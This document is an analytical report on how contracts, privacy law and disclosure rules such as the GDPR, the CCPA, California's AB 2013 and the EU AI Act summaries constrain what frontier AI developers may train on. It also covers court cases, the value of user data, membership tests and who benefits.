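In April 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU, unless they objected. A consumer association in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training.

The court refused on 23 May 2025. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative. It gave weight to several safeguards: Meta used only posts that were already public, removed some direct identifiers, and let users object or make their posts private. Ireland's regulator, which leads on Meta in the EU, had also decided not to block the training.

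The judges held that people who post about their own health on a public account have made that information public. For posts about other people's health, they reasoned that the ban takes effect only once the person concerned asks Meta to remove the data. The Court of Justice had earlier taken a similar approach to search engines, which cannot check every page they index.

That second point is generous to developers and open to question. A search engine lists pages that others have published, whereas Meta chose to build a training set and decided what went into it. The judges also made only a provisional assessment, on an urgent application, and did not refer the question to the Court of Justice.

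The Higher Regional Court in Schleswig rejected a similar application from SOMI, a Dutch foundation, in August 2025. It held that the matter was not urgent because SOMI had waited too long, so the ruling is of little help in judging whether the training was lawful.

The Cologne decision would only partly help OpenAI defend its use of Daniel's chat. OpenAI has safeguards similar to many of Meta's, but that case concerned public posts, and Daniel was writing in private. If another court adopted the decision's reasoning on third parties, the ban on processing health data would protect Ruth only after she asked for removal, and most people in her position never learn that they need to ask.

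### The proposed change to the GDPR

The EU may resolve some of this by legislation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" in two parts, which have moved at very different speeds. One part amended the AI Act, mainly by postponing deadlines, but did not change the GDPR's rules on training. Parliament approved it in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and it has been in force since July.

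The other part would amend the GDPR and is not yet law. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the Commission wanted to let companies rely on legitimate interests to train and operate AI, subject to conditions. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that national governments had deleted the clause from their compromise text of May 2026. They had restored it as Article 88bis by the time they agreed a common position on 21 October, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced.

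People disagree about how much the new article would change. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that many companies already rely on legitimate interests, and that the balancing test would remain because it is part of that legal basis. The right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. The privacy group noyb calls the text a "digital expropriation". It argues in *AI* (2026) that companies' interests would generally prevail, even over people who have never been their customers, and that the listed safeguards add nothing to existing law.

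Cornelißen's reading fits the text better, since the article refers to the provision that contains the balancing test. But noyb has reason to worry about how regulators would apply that test. Once legislators have said that a company may train AI on this basis, a regulator may hesitate to find that the interests of the people whose data is used outweigh the company's.

The rule on health data would probably matter more to Ruth. As Cornelißen describes it, a training set could contain sensitive data only if the company had not set out to collect it. The company would have to delete any such data it found or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. OpenAI did not set out to collect Ruth's diagnosis, so the exception would probably cover it, and the literal reading of *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* would no longer threaten the whole dataset.

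White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments refused to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data, although the Commission had wanted them to. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Digital Omnibus package, whereas noyb lists Germany among the supporters. Both could be partly right, because the German objections that Rudl and Cornelißen describe concern cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, not AI training.

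Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the governments and the Commission can start only after that. Until those negotiations finish, the existing GDPR applies.

### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can fine a developer for unlawful training. The EDPB says they can also order the developer to erase the unlawfully used data or, if that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model itself. They must consider whether the order is proportionate, including whether retraining would solve the problem. The EDPB thinks that unlawful training does not make later use of a model unlawful if the model is truly anonymous. This gives developers a strong reason to stop their models from memorising personal data.

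The United States has more experience with orders to delete models or algorithms. The FTC has required several companies to delete ones they built with wrongly obtained data.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | It used face recognition on stored photos after telling users it would ask first | Models developed with users' photos and videos |
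| WW (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Its app collected data from children without their parents' permission | Algorithms derived from that data |
| Ring, 2023 | It let staff watch customers' private videos and trained algorithms on them without consent | Models derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed |

The Everalbum case is the closest to a dispute over training settings. The company let users in the EU and three US states choose whether to use face recognition, but switched it on for everyone else with no way to turn it off. Unlike a contract claim, the order did not require users to prove that they had lost money.

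These companies settled, so no court had to decide how far the FTC's power extends. Their models were also small and cheap to replace. A frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and may serve hundreds of millions of people, so a regulator would find it hard to justify deleting one over a single chat about Ruth. Deletion would be easier to justify if a developer had knowingly trained on the chats of everyone who had opted out.

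### Unfair terms

European law also restricts contract terms. Under a 1993 directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against the consumer. The rest of the contract normally remains binding. Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has similar rules.

Courts have used this law against technology companies. In 2018 a Paris court struck out more than 250 clauses in Twitter's terms and policies, including the licence Twitter claimed over users' content.

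Pandit and colleagues think the terms of AI services are vulnerable too. All six contracts they studied let the provider change the terms on 30 days' notice, after which the consumer could accept them or leave, and change the service without notice. None clearly described the features the consumer would get. The researchers call the terms "potentially unfair", which is sensible because only a court can decide whether they are unfair.

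A ruling against a training clause might not stop the training. A developer that relies on legitimate interests does not need Daniel's contractual permission to process his personal data. It would lose its licence to copy his copyrighted writing, but it might then rely on the EU's exception for text and data mining. Unfair-terms law is more useful against clauses that limit the developer's liability or let it change its promises.

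Ruth can't invoke this law because she isn't a consumer of the service, but consumer associations can. EU law lets them sue over both unfair terms and privacy violations. A consumer association brought the Cologne case, so an association could also act for people who don't know they are in the data.

### Statutes that depend on contracts

Privacy statutes also require companies to make contracts. Under the GDPR, a controller must have a binding written agreement with each processor, with terms including instructions, security, deletion and audits. OpenAI's DPA exists largely to meet this requirement.

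California requires a written contract that limits what a service provider may do with personal information. A supplier without a compliant contract does not count as a service provider, and a business that gives it data may be selling that data. Under the regulations, a business that never enforces the terms or uses its audit rights may be unable to claim that it had no reason to suspect a violation. Businesses therefore have a legal reason to use even a weak audit clause.

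Companies that send personal data out of the EU often use standard contract clauses that the European Commission adopted in 2021. These clauses let the people the data describes enforce most of the obligations, even though they are not parties to the contract. If a German benefits adviser sent a person's file to a US supplier under these clauses, that person could sue under the contract without ever having seen it.

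### Reach across borders

Privacy statutes have territorial limits, whereas a developer can write one contract for the whole world, although OpenAI has separate consumer terms for Europe. The CCPA protects Ruth if she lives in California, even if Daniel types from Texas. The GDPR covers companies established in the EU and companies elsewhere that offer services to people of any nationality in the EU. If Daniel used ChatGPT in Ohio and Ruth lived in Lisbon, she might have no claim under the GDPR, because OpenAI was offering the service to him and not to her.

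Meta's objection form shows the effect on a single product. In *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026), a US journalist disguised her location and looked at Meta's privacy settings. She found an option to object to Meta AI's use of her information when she appeared to be in London, but not when she appeared to be in the United States. The form itself failed when she appeared to be in London or Belgium, with a message that it was available only in "certain regions". She suspected that Meta relied on the country where a user had created their account.

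Some European users, by contrast, said that Meta asked for their reasons and then approved their objections by email. Cole attributes this option to a GDPR requirement of explicit consent, but if Meta had relied on consent, it would have needed users to opt in. An objection form fits a different legal basis under the GDPR, legitimate interests. Meta evidently has the technology to let people refuse, and offers that option where the law requires it.

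| | Contract | CCPA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | The parties, and outsiders only if the contract provides for it | California residents, though deletion covers only data collected from them | Anyone the data describes, including non-users |
| Waiver | Users can sign away most rights by accepting the terms | A contract cannot waive the statutory rights | A contract cannot waive the statutory rights, but people can consent to particular uses |
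| Unilateral change | The developer can usually change future terms after giving notice | Only legislators or voters can change the statute; a new use may need notice or consent | Only EU legislators can change the statute; a new use needs a legal basis |
| Enforcement | The injured party, often in private arbitration | State regulators; individuals only after certain data breaches | National regulators, individuals and some associations |
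| Remedy | Damages, often capped at $100 or a year's fees; sometimes a court order | Civil penalties and court orders | Fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, compensation for proven harm, and erasure |
| Reach across borders | Wherever the parties agreed to it, though local law may override some terms | Residents of one state, if the company does business there | Companies established in the EU or serving people there |

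## Whether the contracts limit frontier developers' data

A contract can forbid a developer from using certain data without changing what the developer trains on, because the developer may never have wanted the data or may have other data that is just as good. A contract limits a developer's training data only if the developer would otherwise have used the forbidden data, the contract stopped it from doing so, and no cheap substitute existed.

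Economists measure how tightly a limit binds by its shadow price, the most someone would pay to remove it. Suppose a developer's contracts forbid it to use customers' chat logs that would be worth $50 million to it. The developer can instead pay a vendor $5 million for imitation logs worth $45 million, a gain of $40 million. The shadow price of the contracts is the difference, $10 million. If nobody could make imitation logs, the shadow price would be the full $50 million.

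Those figures are invented, and developers do not publish real ones, but the evidence on each kind of data is enough to guess whether its shadow price is high or low. Showing that a contract stopped a developer is harder, because a statute, a password or fear of bad publicity might have had the same effect.

### What real conversations are worth

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has published some of the few measurements from a live product. It trained Tab, a model that suggests edits, on users' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. Cursor reports that the new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had far fewer to reject.

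Cursor later used a similar method on Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe collecting billions of tokens (the short chunks of text that models process) from users' sessions, turning users' reactions into scores, and releasing an updated model as often as every five hours. When they compared versions on real users, the improved version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are small, but a company that updates its model several times a day may be able to accumulate them.

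Academic experiments have also found mostly modest gains. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained small open models on 14,000 real conversations from a public dataset. They used the message that a user sends after reading an answer. Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The researchers show the model the complaint and calculate, for each word of the original answer:

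log [*p*(word, given the conversation and the complaint) ÷ *p*(word, given the conversation alone)]

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to the word. The result is negative for the surplus words, and training makes the model less likely to produce them. A model with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on a test of general helpfulness and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. A model half that size gained eight points on the first test but lost about one point on hard mathematics and coding questions.

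Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that the content of users' feedback helped models with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, think such results understate the value of feedback, because researchers often let another AI model judge the outcome. They asked a larger and a smaller model to improve 1,000 answers that real users had complained about, both with and without showing them the complaint. The larger model fixed 70% of the problems without the complaint and 89% with it. The smaller model fixed 26% without it and 53% with it.

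In cases where the larger model had fixed the problem only when it saw the complaint, an AI judge preferred the corrected answer just 34% of the time. The exact percentages are uncertain, since human and AI graders often disagreed about whether a model had fixed a real user's problem, and the researchers revised individual answers instead of training a model. But if AI judges miss problems that users notice, AI-generated feedback cannot fully replace feedback from users.

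These experiments suggest that real interactions are most useful for teaching a model what people want from it, and less useful for teaching it facts or mathematics. None of them shows what billions of conversations would add to a frontier model.

### Business customers' data

The contracts are most likely to limit developers' training data by restricting the use of business customers' data. They plainly forbid training on this data without the customer's agreement, and there is a great deal of it. Reuters reported in 2025 that business customers provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue.

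Revenue is only a rough guide to how much text passes through a service. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its API processed 6 billion tokens a minute, or about 8.6 trillion a day. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) counted about 18 billion messages a week on consumer plans in July 2025, or 2.6 billion a day. The API handled more text than consumer ChatGPT unless the average message involved well over 3,000 tokens, counting the reply and any earlier conversation the model had to process again. However, much API traffic is repetitive because software often sends the same instructions with every request.

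OpenAI evidently wanted some of this data. In 2025 it offered certain API customers free daily usage, up to a million tokens on its larger models, if they agreed to share their traffic for training. It probably would not have made this offer if it was already using the data in secret.

The developers say they comply, and no public case has shown a frontier developer training on business content in breach of contract. This is weak evidence of compliance, because a customer would struggle to discover a breach. The developers' incentives are better evidence. If Anthropic trained on this data in breach of contract, it would risk most of its revenue for a benefit that might be modest, judging by published experiments, and every engineer who knew about the breach could become a witness.

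AI developers have several substitutes for the customer data that contracts bar them from using. Freelance programmers on consumer plans do much the same work as programmers at a bank, and the developer may train on the freelancers' sessions unless they have opted out. Developers' own employees also provide data. These sources are less useful for work that happens only inside large organisations, such as settling a disputed insurance claim over several months. To train a model to do that work without customers' records, a developer needs someone to recreate it.

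### Data that developers pay people to make

Developers spend heavily on recreating such work. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on reinforcement-learning environments. These are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a sales database, in which a model attempts a task and software scores the result. Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce and grade training examples, said in autumn 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year. By comparison, News Corp's licence to OpenAI is worth at most $50 million a year on average.

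Developers presumably spend some of this money because they don't train on customers' real work. They would need to spend much of it anyway, because a log records what a model did but often not whether it was right, whereas an environment can score thousands of attempts at the same task. The spending therefore shows that developers value data about work, but not how much their contracts cost them.

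A developer's contract with a vendor or contractor rarely stops the developer from training on the data, since the developer commissioned it for that purpose. The contractor's other contracts may restrict training more. Wired reported in January 2026 that OpenAI had asked contractors to upload real work from past jobs after removing confidential material. If a consultant removed too little from an old client report, OpenAI could train on the kind of document that the client's own agreement with OpenAI protects.

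### Consumer chats

Consumer contracts mostly permit training, so they limit the developer only when people opt out or when it has promised to exclude certain material, such as chats deleted before training. The developer loses very little when one person opts out if millions of similar users have left training turned on.

Before September 2025, Anthropic's opt-in rule may well have been a binding limit. The rule excluded most of the data Anthropic wanted, and the company later changed it, which suggests that it found the available substitutes inadequate. A limit that a developer can remove with a pop-up may bind for a while, but it does little to constrain the developer's long-term plans. Constraining those plans would take a statute or a large number of users opting out.

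### Web pages and archives

Many websites forbid scraping in their terms of service, but the developers' filings suggest that these terms do not stop their crawlers. In the EU template, providers describe how they respect rightsholders' reservations. OpenAI says that GPTBot is designed to follow robots.txt and not to get around CAPTCHAs or paywalls. Anthropic says much the same about ClaudeBot. Neither mentions reading a site's terms of service.

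Developers' commitments to follow robots.txt vary. In its notice about model training, Anthropic says without qualification that ClaudeBot respects robots.txt, but in its EU filing it adds "where appropriate". OpenAI goes further by saying it also applies the signals sites give GPTBot in robots.txt to sites in public datasets, where those signals are available. That could protect a site whose pages reached OpenAI through Common Crawl, even if a contract with OpenAI might not.

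Blocking a crawler may also come too late. King and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers admitted to having already scraped as much English-language text from the web as they could. A site that changed its terms in 2024 did not delete the copies developers had already made of its older pages. Developers still have to collect new pages, so one that wants current reporting may have to pay for it.

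Licences matter more for archives that are not online. The owner has the only copy, so a developer cannot get the material without agreeing to the owner's conditions. Those conditions can continue to apply after delivery. Anthropic, for example, says that how long it keeps training data depends partly on limits agreed with the organisations that supplied it. Outsiders rarely see such limits. Developers can cheaply obtain published books without a licence by buying printed copies and scanning them, as Anthropic has done, but they cannot do this for a newspaper's unpublished notes or a laboratory's records.

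### Model-generated data

OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to make synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, according to its EU filing. It also used third-party models and presumably had to follow their suppliers' terms, but the filing does not name those models or describe the terms.

Cursor's experience suggests how much a developer can achieve with synthetic data. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* reports that the model was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. Cursor started from the openly released Chinese model Kimi 2.5, and the result ranked third on an index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor also has real users' data, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from synthetic tasks. Jackson and colleagues say that simulated coding environments have "worked very well", but that the person using the computer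 is much harder to simulate than the computer.

A ban on training with a rival's outputs matters little to a company whose own models are just as good. It matters more to a company that is behind, because the outputs can include solutions to problems that its own models cannot solve. If the US accusations of distillation are correct, several Chinese companies found the outputs valuable enough to train on them despite the contractual ban.

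| Source | What contracts forbid | Evidence of compliance or breach | Main substitutes | Binding limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web | Scraping, on many sites | Promises to follow robots.txt; Reddit alleges breach | Older copies, other sites, licences | Seldom; robots.txt, logins and copyright law do more |
| Licensed archives | Uses outside the licence | Mostly confidential | Printed books; other archives | Yes for unique archives, partly because the owner has the only copy |
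| Consumer interaction data | Training after an opt-out, with exceptions | Developers' statements; unconfirmed reports of settings changing | Other users' chats | Little, and the developer can change the default |
| Business data | Training without the customer's agreement | Developers' statements; no proven breach; strong reasons to comply | Consumer sessions, employees, contractors, simulations | Probably, especially for work inside large organisations |
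| Contractor-made data | Sharing former employers' secrets | Little public evidence | More contractors; synthetic data | Little; the developer commissions the data in order to train on it |
| Model-generated data | Training competing models on a supplier's outputs | US accusations against six Chinese companies | The developer's own models; open models | Little at the frontier; more for companies that are behind |

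### Whether the business promise is really what stops them

GitHub's changes to Copilot are evidence for both sides. Training on Microsoft employees' data raised Copilot's acceptance rates, which shows that GitHub had a substitute for consumers' data. But GitHub then changed its consumer terms, saying that data from real users would cover more diverse uses. It evidently did not think employees' data was enough, and its old consumer policy limited it only until it chose to change the terms.

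But GitHub excluded its Business and Enterprise customers. It presumably gave up valuable data, since professional teams produce plenty of real-world data and GitHub had just argued that such data makes better models. The most likely reason is that those customers would have objected or left.

Market pressure is probably part of what stops developers from using business customers' data. Large customers may have insisted on the limits in any case, and OpenAI could post new business terms with 30 days' notice if it did not fear the reaction. Still, the contract makes that pressure more effective. Customers know what the developer promised, and an engineer ordered to use business logs can point to the clause that forbids it. Without a written promise, a developer could start using the logs gradually and tell itself that nobody had objected.

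The promise probably limits frontier developers' access to knowledge about how organisations do their work, and developers are spending large sums to get that knowledge in other ways. It does not determine the overall size of their training sets. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported more than 10 trillion tokens of text for their 2026 models without relying on customers' business data.

### What California makes developers disclose

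This assessment depends on the developers telling the truth, because outsiders cannot inspect a frontier model's training set. Customers' audit clauses do not solve this problem. Two laws require developers to publish some information about their data.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI for public use to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they trained on. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, when the developer collected the data, whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets, and whether they contain personal information.

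OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's public systems in a few paragraphs. It gives the number of data points as "trillions of tokens" and lists the sources as public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Goodwin notes that Anthropic wrote more but, like OpenAI, did not identify the specific datasets it used. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that Google covered services from Ads to YouTube in one brief statement. It concludes that the filings are too vague to guarantee protection for personal data or to change how developers train.

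The statute would not reveal much about contracts even if developers answered in more detail, because it requires them to disclose whether they licensed a dataset but not whether the licence allowed training. OpenAI's summary mentions that users can opt out but does not discuss business customers.

It is also unclear how much detail California can demand. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition statute. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it compels speech and exposes trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit heard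 xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force.

### What the EU summaries add

The EU's summary is more useful because developers have to answer separately for each kind of source, but the answers are still coarse. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that providers choose from three size bands for text, the largest being "more than 10 trillion tokens". SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, falls into the same band as frontier models. Developers also report whether they used a kind of data but not how much, so one that trained on a thousand conversations ticks the same box as one that trained on a billion. Nobody audits the answers.

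Two developers can also read the same question differently. The template has one question about whether the provider trained on users' interactions "with the AI model" and another about interactions with its other products. OpenAI answered no to the first and yes to the second for GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic answered yes to both for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI probably answered no because the public could not have used GPT-6 Astra before its release, while Anthropic may have counted earlier versions of Claude or its employees' use. The difference in ticked boxes may therefore not reflect a difference in practice.

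OpenAI gave the EU a crawling period that began in about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded, but told California that it started collecting data in about 2018. The earlier date may refer to pages that someone else had archived. A website owner would need to know what the date refers to in order to work out whether OpenAI copied a page before or after the site's terms changed.

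AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) scores Anthropic's summary at 56% for transparency overall, but only 45% for its section on user data and 35% for its section on private datasets, two of the sections where contracts matter most. AIAL notes that Anthropic did not list the services that supplied user data.

By 2 December 2026, AIAL had found 80 summaries and thought that another 46 models should have had one. The highest grades went to open projects such as Pleias and Apertus. These projects show that a detailed summary is possible, although a project that publishes its datasets has fewer secrets to protect. The European Commission's AI Office is examining compliance, and Maynard puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

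### Testing a model for a particular text

Researchers can also test a model to try to find out what it was trained on. A membership test checks whether a particular text was in the training set. The simplest kind measures the probability the model assigns to each word of the text. A model usually predicts a text better if it was trained on it, but it also predicts clichés and standard legal clauses well, so a high score proves little without something to compare it with.

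In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues tried several tests for whether a text was in a model's training data, using the Pythia models, whose training data is public. The tests barely beat guessing in most settings, partly because a model is usually trained on a given text only once or a few times. Some earlier tests appeared to work because researchers compared old texts from the training set with newer ones outside it, so the tests were partly detecting the difference in date.

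Testing whether a model was trained on a whole collection is easier than testing for a single text, because many weak signals can add up to a strong one. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss examined 34 of O'Reilly Media's books in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025). They asked models to pick out the real passage from paraphrases, and compared books published before and after the models' training period. On paywalled text, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 82% on a scale where 50% is chance. The much smaller GPT-4o mini scored about 50%, which makes it less likely that the older passages were easier to recognise even without training on them.

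That result is suggestive, but the researchers could not tell how the text reached OpenAI. It might have come from a pirate library or from users who pasted passages into ChatGPT. One of the researchers founded the company that publishes the books.

Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that most of these tests cannot give a reliable rate of false accusations. Calculating that rate requires knowing how the same model would score if it had never seen the text, and nobody can retrain a frontier model to find out. They recommend evidence that avoids this problem, such as long passages a model repeats word for word or random strings the owner planted in advance.

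A business customer could use the second method by generating 1,000 random strings, choosing one by lot to put in its files and keeping the other 999 secret. If the planted string is the most familiar of the 1,000 to a later model, the probability of that happening by chance is one in 1,000. The customer would need to measure familiarity, which developers often make difficult by hiding the model's probabilities.

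Planting the same string many times would be of limited help to the customer. Meeus and colleagues found in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) that long planted sequences left detectable traces in a 1.3-billion-parameter model only after about 1,000 repetitions, and even then the test was far from perfect. Developers also often remove repeated text before training, which would remove most of the copies.

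Even a perfect test of whether a model trained on a document would not show whether the developer broke a contract. Suppose an engineering firm shows that an OpenAI model trained on its tender for a bridge. The text could have come from the firm's business account, which would be a breach. It could also have come from an employee's personal account, the client's website or a contractor who used to work at the firm. The firm would need OpenAI's records to find out which.

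### Evidence that would settle the question

To check whether a developer keeps its promise, an independent auditor could draw a random sample of its business conversations and search the training set for them. If none of 1,000 sampled conversations turned up, the auditor could be 95% confident that the developer had used fewer than about 0.3% of all its business conversations. The auditor would also need the developer's records of where each dataset came from, because a search for exact text would miss conversations the developer had summarised or rewritten as synthetic examples.

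Some legislators want developers to disclose more about their training data. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes a European Parliament report that calls for an itemised list of copyright-protected training content. It also describes a US bill that would make developers publish a record of their training data. Either proposal would help publishers more than business customers, whose confidential chats should not appear on a public list. None of the instruments the paper surveys would require developers to measure how much a particular work influenced a model's outputs.

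Finding out how much the contracts limit developers would take an experiment. A developer could train two otherwise identical models, one with data from business customers who had agreed to share it and one with contractor-made and synthetic data that cost the same to obtain. The restriction on business customers' data would be a serious limit if the first model were clearly better at work it had not been trained on, and would hardly matter if the two performed about equally. Customers who agree to share may not be typical, so the developer would have to choose tasks common to those who share and those who don't.

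Internal documents could show whether the contract was the reason a developer did not train on business logs. If an engineer asked for the logs and the legal department refused, that would be strong evidence that it was. Developers may also have already tested whether the logs would improve their models, since they routinely run such tests before paying for more data.

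## Who gains and who loses

Critics say this patchwork of contracts favours parties who are already strong. S&P Global (2026) describes businesses racing to keep their data out of AI training while consumers become data "donors", often without realising it. It says a future with two distinct classes of AI user is easy to imagine.

Spelled out, the argument has four premises.

1. Parties get protection for their data in proportion to their bargaining power.
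2. Most people have no bargaining power because they accept standard terms unread.
3. People who appear in someone else's data have no contract to protect them.
4. Companies with many users obtain data that their rivals cannot buy.

If all four are true, the contracts move valuable data from people with little power to powerful companies, and then help those companies stay ahead.

### Protection and bargaining power

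The US government is trying to use its great power as a customer. In early 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) drafted a clause for federal AI contracts that would give suppliers only a limited, revocable licence to use government data. According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*, the clause's prohibitions would apply regardless of what an AI company's own commercial policies allowed. Suppliers objected. The law firm PilieroMazza says the revised draft of June 2026 covers only contracts in which a large language model processes government data, but gives those contractors far more detailed obligations.

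Even the government's existing rule against training on non-public agency data has gaps. Under OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), it does not cover common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors.

Customers with little bargaining power often get the same promise as those with more. OpenAI offers the same standard agreement to a two-person company that spends $5 a month on its API and to a large firm, so both get the same promise not to train on their data. Small firms therefore benefit from terms that large firms would have insisted on anyway.

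Smaller business customers get the basic promise but not the extras. Large banks helped Anthropic design its new retention system, and Atlassian lets only Enterprise customers refuse the use of their metadata. Consumers don't get even the basic promise, however much they pay. Whether the supplier classes a customer as a business therefore matters most, and bargaining power mostly decides what else the customer gets.

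### Terms that nobody reads

There is good evidence that people don't read terms. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network whose terms required them to give up their first-born child as payment. Almost all of them missed the clause.

Woods objects that people are content with the terms. A more persuasive objection is that a few attentive readers can protect everyone else. Most Zoom users never read the clause that caused the 2023 dispute, but they all benefited when Zoom withdrew it.

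This works only for clauses that attract attention and that a company can do without. Training on consumer chats by default has attracted plenty of attention, and companies still do it. The premise is right that individuals have no bargaining power, but wrong about the reason. Users who read the terms carefully have the same choices as those who don't: change the setting, accept the default or leave.

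Even when refusing is simple, few people may do it. In January 2026 California launched a free service that lets residents tell data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, to delete their data. By May more than 285,000 people were using it, according to IAPP's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*. That is under 1% of the state's population. The others may not mind brokers having their data, or may never have heard of the service.

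### People without a contract

People who appear in other people's chats have no contract with the developer. They may not need one, because a promise not to train on a law firm's files protects everyone named in those files. Privacy statutes also cover some people whom contracts leave out.

But the promise belongs to the law firm, which can waive it without asking its clients. Statutory rights are more secure, but people can seldom use them unless they know that a developer has their data. Woods notes that contracts scholars, including Aditi Bagchi, have criticised contract law for paying much more attention to the parties' interests than to outsiders'. This premise is the best supported of the four, and it would still be true if every user read every term.

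### Data that rivals cannot buy

Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data, Layered Power* that dominant technology companies increasingly get their advantage from combining data across several markets, rather than from any one dataset. Meta, for example, can train on public Facebook posts and conversations with its AI, while a start-up has neither.

Rivals can use substitutes such as synthetic data, as Cursor did, or buy examples made by experts. But Cursor could also learn from its own users. A new company with no users has to attract them with a weaker product, or buy imitations of the data an established company collects by running its service.

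Licensing also favours large developers. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, collected 73 publicly reported data deals and found that OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of them. Google can easily afford its licence for Reddit's posts, but the same fee could exceed a start-up's budget. Large developers still have a greater advantage in live user data than in data that rivals can buy. Nobody outside these developers knows how much their users' data improves a frontier model, so it is unclear whether this advantage is decisive.

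### What each party gets

| Party | What it gets | What it gives up | What it could negotiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large enterprises and governments | A promise against training; control over retention | Higher fees; some content for abuse checks | Stricter wording, exemptions from new rules, their own clauses |
| Small firms | Usually the same basic promise from AI suppliers | Usage data, feedback and sometimes de-identified content | Very little; they can change settings or supplier |
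| Individual users | A free or inexpensive service and usually an opt-out | Chats by default; often the right to sue as a group | Nothing alone |
| People mentioned in chats | Nothing by contract | Control over what others disclose about them | Nothing, though some have statutory rights |
| Authors and publishers | Licence fees, mostly for large publishers | Exclusive control of their work; possibly readers | Price and permitted uses, if they own a large or unique collection |
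| Platforms that hold others' content | Licence fees and a better product | Some of their users' trust | Price, deletion rules and technical access |
| Established AI developers | Data from their own users | Most business customers' data; licence fees | Most things, since they write their own terms |
| New entrants | Open models and purchased data | The right to build rivals from leading models' outputs | Small or specialised licences |

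Authors have less bargaining power than their publishers. Fagan (2026) asks whether owners of valuable material are likely to withdraw it and whether voluntary bargaining could prevent that. A large news group can credibly threaten to withdraw because developers need new reporting, but no developer would notice if one novelist did. A novelist's best chance is to negotiate with the publisher. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 a book for a three-year AI licence and let them refuse.

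It is unusual for a deal to share revenue with the people who made the material. Only six of the deals that Jia and colleagues found mentioned doing so, and only one of those had a published amount, $2,500. Another 15 deals had published prices, totaling $677.3 million, and no revenue sharing. The researchers acknowledge that public deals are not a representative sample, since they are disproportionately large, American and in English.

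### Reddit's income and its users' share

Reddit sells the posts its users write. In most countries, users grant Reddit a royalty-free, perpetual and irrevocable licence that it can pass on to others, as The Stack's *Reddit AI training deal* reported in 2024. The version of the licence in force since July 2026 expressly includes AI training, according to Redact's *Reddit sells your posts to train AI*.

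Jia and colleagues contrast the $203 million that Reddit "banked" from data licences with the $0 it paid its users. The comparison is fair, but "banked" is wrong because the $203 million was the total value of multi-year contracts.

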